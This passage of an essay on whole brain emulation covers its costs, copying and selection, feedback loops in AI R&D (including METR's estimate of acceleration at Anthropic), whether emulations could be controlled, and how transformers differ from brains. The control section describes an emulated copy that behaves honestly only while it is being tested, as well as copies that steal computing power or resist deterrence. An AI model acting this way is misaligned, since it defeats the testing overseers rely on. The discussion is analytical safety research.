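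djbinder's prices describe an emulation that arrives in the next year or so, which almost nobody expects. If the cost of computing and memory halved every two years for twenty years, $40,000 an hour would become about $40. Memory has tended to improve more slowly than processing speed, so that may be too hopeful. But if Schons is right that the neuroscience will take until the late 2040s, the first human emulation could be much easier to copy than today's figures suggest.

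Copying an emulation produces more workers of the same quality. Hanson expects employers to train one emulation in a skill for years and then copy it, which spreads the cost of training over every copy. He also expects them to make short-lived copies for single tasks. A thousand copies of the bookkeeper from earlier sections could do much more accounting than she could alone, but they would share her blind spots, so they'd be bad at catching one another's mistakes.

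Some work also can't be divided. If a fraction p of a project can be shared among N copies and the rest must be done in sequence, the project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Under Amdahl's law, if 90% of the work can be divided among copies, 20 copies finish about 6.9 times sooner than one, and a million copies only 10 times sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this limit at the AI company Anthropic, where human review became the slowest step as its model Claude wrote more of the code.

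### Selecting the best copies

A project could scan many people and copy only the most capable. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand originals. If an ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Testing a thousand times as many people adds only about 1.7 standard deviations, and selection can't go beyond the most capable person willing to have their brain destroyed by the scan.

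Copies of one person all begin with the same abilities, so there is less to select from. Operators could still give a hundred copies the same problem and keep the best answer. This works well when good answers are easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but badly for choosing which research problem to spend ten years on.

Selection can go further if operators introduce differences between the copies. They could make random changes to the brain model, keep the variants that do best and repeat. This is the simulated evolution that Chalmers favoured, but started from a human brain instead of from scratch. It doesn't require anyone to understand why a change helped. At $40,000 an hour, testing each variant for a month at real time would cost about $29 million, so a generation of 1,000 variants would cost $29 billion. Running at 5 times real time would cut that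 to about $6 billion per generation. Most random changes to a working brain would presumably make it worse, and each damaged variant might be a person who is suffering.

### Editing or enlarging the brain

Reading an emulation's code is little help in improving it. The program is fairly short and consists mostly of equations for neurons and synapses. Nearly everything that makes the emulation a particular person is in the data, trillions of unlabelled numbers describing synapses. Similarly, AI companies can't explain what most of the parameters in their language models do, even though they have every one on file.

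Some edits might help anyway. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice did better on several tests of learning and memory. Two years later, other researchers found that mice with the same change were more sensitive to persistent pain. So a single change can improve a brain, but its side effects may go unnoticed for years until someone tests for them.

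An emulation would be an excellent place to look for such changes. Researchers could save the model, alter one kind of receptor throughout it, run the altered and unaltered versions side by side, and restore the saved copy if something went wrong. They could start with mice, because a mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a human. If the cost fell in proportion, an emulated mouse would cost roughly $33 an hour, and a thousand month-long tests would cost about $24 million. However, changes that helped an emulated mouse might not help a person.

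Enlarging the brain seems less promising as a quick fix. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence in people, so differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in test scores. New neurons would also need connections, and the model's plasticity would take time to make them useful. Sotala suggests going further and giving a digital mind new modules for tasks that evolution never prepared people for. Somebody would have to design those modules and find out how to connect them to the brain. For many tasks, it would be much easier to give the emulation ordinary software to use.

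Hanson expects only minor tweaks to emulations, because he thinks brains will remain too hard to understand for anyone to redesign them. That seems right for the first emulations. After years of cheap experiments on emulations, researchers might make larger improvements, and emulation could become an extendible method, meaning one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. There is currently no evidence about how far such improvements could go.

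### Doing ordinary AI research

An emulated AI researcher could continue her research without modifying her own brain. She might make emulations cheaper to run, or build a more capable AI that isn't modelled on a brain. Chalmers's argument depends on this route.

On djbinder's figures, though, one per cent of the world's chips would supply the equivalent of about 100 emulated researchers, and the AI companies already employ far more people than that. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Researchers already use such models heavily. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, rose to about $600 a day by late August 2026. At that rate, the money needed for one hour of emulation would cover more than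 two months of a researcher's spending on coding agents.

If AGI comes first, emulated researchers would join a field where much cheaper AI systems already help with research. They would matter far more if emulation came first, or if they could do something the AI systems couldn't.

### When improvement feeds on itself

More researchers produce faster progress, but they don't necessarily produce *accelerating* progress. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

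Let S be the efficiency of the emulation software, so that doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Economists often describe progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is how fast the software improves, R is the amount of research effort, and a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the return to more effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves that percentage.

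Now suppose emulations do all the research on a fixed number of chips. R then grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = a S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of a S^(λ−β), which rises with S only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. If instead λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the first four doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and ten take about 75 years. The emulations do all the research in both cases, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee acceleration.

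Ten doublings of efficiency would also reduce the number of chips needed from 20,000 to about 20, close to the 15 in Carlsmith's estimate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 3.4 years, which can't happen. S would stop growing once the software was as efficient as it could be, whatever the values of λ and β.

The exponents may also change before that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a loop can produce a short spurt of growth and then stall. One cause is that researchers speed up one part of a program while the rest stays as slow. For example, the event-driven method described earlier speeds up the synapses but not the neurons. The chips also set a limit, since a program that already runs at half the speed they allow can double its speed only once.

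### The evidence from AI systems that help build AI

Nobody can measure λ and β for emulations that don't exist. The closest evidence comes from language models, which now do much of the work of building their successors.

The debate about that evidence is muddled because people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that some use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham, the paper's lead author, also works at METR. He and his co-authors ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

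Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. "Leads" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At that time the company had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, so the large rise in the share of work that AI leads had not yet been matched by an equally large rise in speed.

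Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate three links:

1. Before AI did much of the research, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled each year. A given percentage increase in effort therefore bought about the same percentage increase in efficiency, which puts λ and β about level.
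2. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. So each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%, or the gain won't be enough to produce the next point.

For the third link, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models released more than a year apart, with a gap of 16 points on the index. AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the return is rising. The calculation is rough, and the true threshold could easily be some way above or below 15%.

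A loop this weak could still make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. If one point of progress leads to another 9/15, or 0.6, of a point, that leads to a further 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same idea using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Improvements amplify themselves only if this number is above 1, and raising the baseline productivity of research can speed up progress without changing the number.

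METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation of the company's internal data. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have been gaining capability 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

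The interval around the new estimate includes values well below 2, so the estimate doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's September finding. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later report, on Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR got a higher figure because its data included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

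The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

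AI progress can also speed up without a feedback loop from AI-driven research, for example when researchers find a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

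The largest estimates come from informal polls in October, in which Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a 16-point gain would have to raise research productivity about 12-fold to reach the threshold (e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7). The match is a coincidence, because the October model is newer than the ones in their comparison and presumably scores higher, so it would need a larger productivity gain to reach the threshold. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff gave quick answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

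An earlier survey by METR (2026) describes another way such answers mislead. People with an AI assistant take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Someone who makes forty charts in the time four used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but may not have needed the other thirty-six.

AI systems working alone have had less impressive results. In July 2026 METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which human enthusiasts had already made 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, so human experts might have gained about 4% with the same budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the AI systems made only small contributions. The easy gains had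 already been made, though, and newer models may do better. At Anthropic, too, research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

The evidence supports a feedback loop that has sped up progress at one company, Anthropic, perhaps by a factor of about two. It doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing and staff were growing throughout. METR saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on a short run of recent models, and Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could interrupt the trend, including shortages of data or of computing for experiments.

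A better training method usually makes the next language model more intelligent, and that model can then contribute better ideas to the research, whereas a better way to run an emulation produces the same person more cheaply. Unless someone learned how to improve a brain by editing it, an emulation's feedback loop would therefore have to come from running more copies or running them faster.

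## Could people keep control of emulations?

People control an emulation if they can see what it is doing, limit what it can reach, and stop or change it when they need to. Whether they can do this depends on more than how capable the emulation is. Programmers have made chess programs far better than the best human players and have never had trouble switching one off. Soldiers who carry out a coup, by contrast, are usually no cleverer than the government they overthrow, but they win because they are numerous, armed and working together.

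A few slow emulations in a guarded data centre should be fairly easy to govern, since they would have no bodies and someone else would control their power supply. Ten million fast ones that did much of the world's work would be far harder to govern, even if none was more intelligent than a human bookkeeper.

### The case that emulations are safer than other AI

A faithful emulation starts with the goals of the person it copies, while an AI built from scratch might end up with goals nobody intended. People also have long experience of what other people want and how they misbehave. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" for this reason. Governments and companies could prepare laws, audits and vetting before the first emulation existed.

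Some opponents of emulation research accept this argument. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be mostly aligned (it would want roughly what people want) and might even protect humanity from more dangerous AI. The essay objects to what the research would produce before it achieved a true emulation.

Salamon also argues that emulations could give a leading country more time to make AI safe. Suppose the country is four years ahead of its rivals, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time. At 5 times real time, about the fastest the 20,000-chip machine described earlier could run them, they would have 20 years. That would still be useful, but only if the country used the time for safety instead of extending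 its lead.

Fast emulations would also find it easier to supervise AI experiments, because the AI would seem slower to them. Better computers would speed up the emulated researchers as well as the AI.

### Human motives and imperfect copies

Bostrom (2014) remarks in *Superintelligence* that whether human motives are reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. People lie, hold grudges and want power. Most of them do limited harm, partly because others can outvote, arrest or outlive them. These checks would be weaker against an emulation that could run as a thousand copies and never grow old.

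In the 2026 memo, djbinder doubts that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The memo also argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into testing it. An emulation would be easier to inspect than a person because its operators could record every simulated neuron, but they would still have to work out what the recordings meant.

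(One commenter on *Superintelligence 27*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested learning from elephants, which are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.)

An imperfect copy might not share the original's motives. Dopamine agonists relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17% of those taking the drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. The study didn't assign the drugs at random, but doctors have often seen such behaviour begin after patients start the drug and stop when the dose is reduced. If a small change at one family of receptors can make a cautious person gamble, slightly wrong receptors in a brain model might change its behaviour in a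 similar way.

djbinder thinks an upload could easily turn out to be, in effect, drunk or insane. Operators would probably notice that within minutes. A copy that felt slightly less guilt about lying would be more dangerous, because it could pass every test of memory and skill.

Deliberate changes carry the same risk. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". If a project altered copies at random and kept those with the best exam results, it would also keep any changes to their values that the exam didn't measure. Training artificial parts to fill gaps in the brain data also weakens the case for safety, because the reason to trust an emulation was that its parts worked like a human's.

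### Testing and selecting copies

Operators could test an emulation's character more thoroughly than any employer can test a person's. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines saving someone's emulation as a file, then putting many copies through psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly.

Suppose operators give 1,000 fresh copies of the bookkeeper a chance to steal from a client, and none does. If the trials are independent, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 copies would steal in that situation. But if they put a million copies to work, up to about 3,000 might still steal. The bookkeeper also knows that she is an emulation, so if she were a careful thief, she would expect tests and behave honestly during them. And if the tests missed a situation in which she would steal,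 nearly all her copies might do so together.

A tested copy could still change its mind after a year at work. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short time and starting another from the tested file. The operators could save the bookkeeper on her best morning, wake a copy whenever a task came in, and delete it an hour later, before it got tired or bored. Shulman suggests that this might also multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

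Most people would object to being deleted every hour. Those who didn't would have an advantage at work, which could determine whose copies survived. Hanson expects employers to keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of running one. At that point, according to Shulman, even a modestly more productive line of copies could outbid the rest for computers. After many rounds of this competition, most emulations might accept orders and deletion without complaint.

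The same competition could favour more dangerous traits. If an alteration raises output but sometimes changes a copy's values, an operator who refuses it may lose business to one who accepts it. A government could ban such alterations, but Shulman fears that countries with looser rules would grow so much faster that others would have to loosen theirs. He has in mind cheap copies and an economy that doubles in weeks. If each copy cost $40,000 an hour, there would be few buyers, and governments would have plenty of time to regulate.

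### Groups that act as one

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In his extreme example, two countries can each destroy the other with a first strike, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would give ordinary people a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could restore the lost 90% from saved files once it had built new computers, so the threat might not deter it.

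The example makes recovery look too easy. Retaliation would also destroy most of the attacker's chips and power stations, and any country that had stayed out of the war would then be much stronger than the attacker. But Shulman is still right that people who don't mind dying are harder to deter.

Close coordination could also help people keep order. A government could staff its police with copies of one carefully tested person and restart them regularly from the same file, so that their views never drifted. Shulman points out that there could be one such officer for every resident. These officers might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Under a dictatorship, somebody would fully control the emulations, but nearly everyone else would be worse off.

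A better use might be checking compliance with treaties. Countries resist inspections partly because inspectors learn secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams that include emulations loyal to each side and run inside a program that all sides can examine. The teams could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. After each inspection, the operators would restore the team to its earlier state, so the inspectors would forget everything they had learned except what they had reported.

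Shulman thinks that superorganisms would make it easier for one power to govern the world. Hanson disagrees with this broader forecast. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he treats Shulman's paper as support for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule, whereas in *The Age of Em* he describes a world of many competing clans of copies. Even copies that share values can find it hard to work together, because they learn different facts, and somebody has to collect those facts and decide what to do. Frequent resets make this harder, since a copy restored to its morning state forgets what it learned that afternoon.

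Hanson also suggests that ordinary humans could live off their investments. Emulations would depend on the same property laws, so they would have a reason not to rob humans, much as workers today don't seize pensioners' savings. This is plausible for a while, but at the thousand-fold speed he imagines, emulations would live through a thousand years of their own history in one human year, and very few systems of property have lasted that long.

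### Whether emulations could steal computers

Every copy of an emulation needs chips to run on. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that much of the risk depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants more copies has to pay for the computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, the number of copies could grow as fast as a group could break into data centres, and emulation would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries.

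Given the figures in the previous section, an emulation would be difficult to steal. A brain model that fits on about 20,000 chips is roughly 2 petabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The thief would also need 20,000 chips to run the copy, and if those were stolen too, their owner would notice. If a copy needed only 20 chips, as it might after decades of progress, neither obstacle would matter much.

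Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, while computers are slower and its effects would be more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. Many stored scans would presumably be ready by the time a working model appeared, so no one person's copies would get a long head start.

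They tentatively favour open research and open software because they think the computers running emulations can probably be kept secure. If that's wrong, openness may make things worse, because a thief who stole the chips would already have the software.

### One dangerous transition or two

Even if emulations arrived first and behaved well, somebody would probably later build a more powerful AI that wasn't based on a brain. Bostrom calls this the second transition. Salamon agrees that a world with emulations wouldn't stay as it was, because emulated researchers could design such an AI faster than human researchers could.

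A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let a be the chance of disaster if AI comes first, b the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and c the chance of disaster when AI follows them. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − b)(1 − c) > 1 − a

Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%. For emulation first to be the safer choice, c must then be below about 11%, so having emulations around would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half. If b stays at 10% but a is only 5%, emulation first is the worse choice even when c is zero. If a is 50%, c only has to be below about 44%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the argument for emulation first appeals most to people who are very worried about AI.

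A slower arrival of emulations might keep b low. Bostrom isn't sure why it should be slower, but he offers two possible reasons. Emulations use computing less efficiently than AI could, so the world's spare chips would support fewer of them. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers, not in intelligence. *Superintelligence 27* disputes that the arrival would be slower, saying emulation offers an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. An almost correct brain model may be useless, so adding the last missing piece could suddenly turn it into a worker.

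The more serious difficulty is that a project aiming at emulation might produce something else. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected a crude emulation with "a distorted human-ish mind" to come before a perfect one, and thought brain-inspired AI would probably come before either. He considered brain-inspired AI the least safe route, since it could combine poorly understood pieces of the brain without preserving human motives.

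If a is 20%, b is 10% and c is 5%, the chance of avoiding disaster is 85.5% with emulation first and 80% with AI first. But if the project has more than about a 22% chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead, and that AI has a 40% chance of causing disaster, the project does more harm than good.

A single secret project might avoid the problem by publishing nothing until it had a complete emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such a project would probably leak, because it would need many people and because news that a method works helps others find it. But the essay also says that brain mapping may be helpful if it doesn't uncover how the brain learns, and that an emulation project would have little dangerous knowledge left to leak if a company such as Flourish had already found the brain's learning methods.

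### Emulations as trusted workers

Some supporters want emulations mainly as a source of human judgement they can trust. They would copy a few wise and careful people and have the copies check the work of AI systems. A bolder plan is to make such a copy gradually more intelligent, in the hope that it would keep its values. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI* suggests emulation could also help by improving our understanding of human nature.

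*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations would arrive too late to help, after AGI, and would cost far more than hiring the same people. Volunteers would have to let the scan destroy their brains, and no one could be sure that the emulation was still the person they trusted.

djbinder is no more hopeful about using an emulation as a working example of human values. One person's values aren't everybody's, researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a good deal about human morality from text. The plan to enhance an emulation has a different problem, because everyone else would have to stop improving AI while it was carried out.

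For this reason, djbinder sees a worldwide halt to AI development as the best case for emulation, and tries to estimate how much early funding would help in that case. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The money matters only if the halt collapses in the interval it saved, which has a probability of about

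hΔe^(−hT)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and the probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a probability of at most 0.9%. The memo puts the chance of a halt in which emulations would be useful at 1%, so the chance that the money would make the difference is at most about 1 in 11,000. Both guesses are uncertain, and if such a halt were ten times as likely, the result would be ten times as large.

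Schons has also lost some confidence. In his essay for Asimov Press, he writes that he took up emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. He hoped that AI models with human thought and behaviour taken directly from brains would act more in line with human values. He is now "less certain" because AI is developing so quickly, and he puts more weight on benefits to science and medicine. The speed of AI development isn't evidence that emulations would be dangerous.

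### What operators may do to an emulation

Most of these methods of control rely on operators being free to pause, delete and edit an emulation. If the emulation is conscious, they would be doing these things to a person.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. An experimenter who wouldn't hurt a mouse without a good reason shouldn't hurt an emulated mouse without one either. By the same reasoning, an emulated bookkeeper would have about the same moral claims as the original.

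Pausing her is probably the least harmful of the three. If the file is safe, a pause resembles dreamless sleep, although in a ten-year pause she would miss a good part of her friends' lives. Deletion is harder to judge. If an hour-old copy is deleted and the original file survives, some would say that she loses only an hour of memory, and others that somebody dies. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third of them thought that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

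She might agree in advance to be deleted and then change her mind shortly beforehand. An operator who deleted her anyway would be relying on consent she had withdrawn. Choosing only people who would never withdraw consent brings back the pressure towards obedience that Shulman describes.

Editing is the most troubling, because it's how developers normally correct software. If a language model behaves badly, they train it further. Doing the same to an emulation means altering a person's character, perhaps against her will. Even testing involves deceiving her, possibly thousands of times, and some tests would be frightening. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes this as a conflict between avoiding AI systems that threaten people and avoiding the mistreatment of systems that deserve moral consideration. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule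 out the close control she describes.

Moral status wouldn't rule out every kind of control. Societies already lock up dangerous people, so people could still have the right to pause an emulation in an emergency, perhaps with a hearing afterwards. Operators could also restrict her access to networks, keep a record of her messages and limit how fast she runs. She would notice the speed limit only by looking at a clock. Limiting the number of copies would directly reduce the danger of having many emulations, without harming any that already exist.

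## How language models compute and learn, compared with brains

An emulation would resemble a person because its builders copied that person's brain. Developers build language models without measuring anyone's brain, so any resemblance to a brain needs another explanation, such as the human text the models learn from.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. GPT-3, from 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI described its layout in detail. Newer models differ in many ways but take the same basic steps. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the model has reached the last word, which we can treat as one token.

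1. Embedding. The program looks the token up in a table of 50,257 entries and gets a list of 12,288 numbers, called a vector. It adds more numbers to mark the token's position.
2. Attention. The program mixes in information from the earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector.
3. Feed-forward layer. Working on this token alone, the program uses the vector to calculate the activity of 49,152 units, most of which end up close to zero. It combines them back into 12,288 numbers and adds those to the vector too.
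4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 through 96 layers. Each layer has about 1.8 billion parameters of its own, two-thirds of them in the feed-forward step.
5. Output. The program turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Attention is the least obvious of these steps. The program calculates a "query", q, from the vector for "cabinet". From the vector of each token so far, it calculates a "key", k, and a "value", v. The weight on token j is then

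a_j = e^(q·k_j/√d) / Σ e^(q·k_i/√d)

Here q·k_j measures how well the query matches the key, d is the number of entries in the key, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The program adds up the values in these proportions. If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, the first gets about 94% of the weight. GPT-3 does this 96 times in parallel in every layer, with different queries and keys. One of these calculations might match "cabinet" with "keys" and carry forward the fact that the subject is plural, which makes "are" more probable than "is".

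### One sentence through the human language system

Now suppose someone hears the sentence "He spread the warm bread with socks." The inner ear turns the sound into spikes, which reach the auditory cortex within a few hundredths of a second. Neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe respond to particular speech sounds. Activity then spreads through the language network, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas respond to writing and sign language as well as speech, and their activity builds up as words combine into phrases.

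In a 1980 experiment using this sentence, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found that the voltage at the scalp dipped about 400 milliseconds after the word "socks". Later work showed that the less predictable a word is, the bigger the dip. So the brain, like a transformer, seems to use context to prepare for what comes next. People say two or three words a second, so the next word has often begun before the brain has finished processing the last one.

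Less is known about what happens next. Other brain systems must work out who "he" is and why he would do this to the bread. Researchers know roughly which areas take part and when, but they can't trace the processing of the sentence from neuron to neuron. In a transformer, they can record every number in every layer, although it's often hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### Comparing the parts

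A language model meets none of the criteria for a minimal emulation set out by Zanichelli and colleagues. It includes none of a brain's neurons, its connections come from training instead of a connectome, and it has no neuromodulation. Its units are nearly all of one type, don't spike, and have no timescale.

The table compares a brain with GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 whose Chinese developers published unusually full details. The last column covers the main additions of 2025 and 2026, which are long written reasoning, stored notes, and tools such as search engines and programming environments.

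| | Human brain | Language model | Have the additions narrowed the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 86 billion neurons | 4.7 million feed-forward units (GPT-3) | No |
| Connections | About 170 trillion synapses | 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) or 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | No, though models have grown |
| Recurrence | Loops throughout | None while processing one token | Yes, a good deal |
| Learning rule | Mostly local changes at synapses | Backpropagation | No |
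| Language experience | Up to about 100 million words by age 13 | About 11 trillion words (DeepSeek-V3) | No |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts per H100 chip | No, long reasoning uses more |
| Memory in use | Three or four items | Up to a million tokens in some models | Partly, since notes can outlast a conversation |
| Learning after deployment | Continuous | None in the parameters | Partly |

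Synapses and parameters work differently, so the human brain having about 250 times as many synapses as DeepSeek-V3 has parameters doesn't show that the model is 250 times too small. A parameter is a number, fixed after training, that the program reuses across tokens. A synapse joins two particular cells, temporarily weakens with use, and usually either excites or inhibits, whereas training can turn a parameter from positive to negative. Attention also calculates new connection strengths for every text, and these aren't counted as parameters. Nor is one artificial unit equivalent to one neuron. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well.

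The brain's loops let activity sustain itself after a stimulus has gone. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the near-absence of such self-driven activity in transformers a key difference. They add that the difference is smaller than it might be because the layers run one after another, so they can work like successive moments in a loop, and because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input.

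Reasoning models use this second loop heavily. If a model with GPT-3's layout writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs 960,000 layers in sequence, compared with 96 for a single token. However, only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and one choice among 50,257 carries less than 16 bits. Later tokens can also use attention to read the vectors of earlier ones, but only at the same layer. The loop stops when the answer is finished, while a resting brain stays active.

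Training differs more from what brains do. Backpropagation sends an exact error signal back to every parameter, through the same connection strengths that produced the output. Nobody has found a pathway in the brain that could deliver such an exact signal to each synapse. Synapses respond to the activity of the two cells they join and to widely spread chemicals such as dopamine. The brain might still do something similar. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network could learn even when the error travelled back through fixed random connections, though this worked poorly in later tests on hard image tasks. Reinforcement learning gives a language model a reward, as an animal might get, but still uses backpropagation to adjust the parameters.

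DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which contain about 110,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Part of the gap exists because the models learn many facts that children don't, such as the tax codes of several countries. Children also learn by seeing and handling things and by talking with people who respond. In the BabyLM competition, researchers have trained small models on 100 million words or fewer. The best do well on tests of grammar, but general knowledge and reasoning seem to need far more text.

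Whether a language model or a brain uses less energy depends on the task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. Gemini may well use less energy to draft a page of text than the writer's brain would. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses very roughly 20 times as much energy as one that answers in 500. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 2 gigawatt-hours at 700 watts a chip, which is about 560 times what a brain uses in its first 20 years, though one training run can then serve millions of people.

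As Dehaene and Naccache point out, attention gives a transformer equal access to all the text so far. No person has that kind of access to a book. But a model with frozen weights keeps no lasting memory of its own experiences. Notes help with anything the model can put into words, and a program it wrote last week can serve as a sort of acquired skill. Notes help less with abilities that take practice, just as a person could fill a notebook with advice about the violin and still be unable to play it.

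### Language and thought

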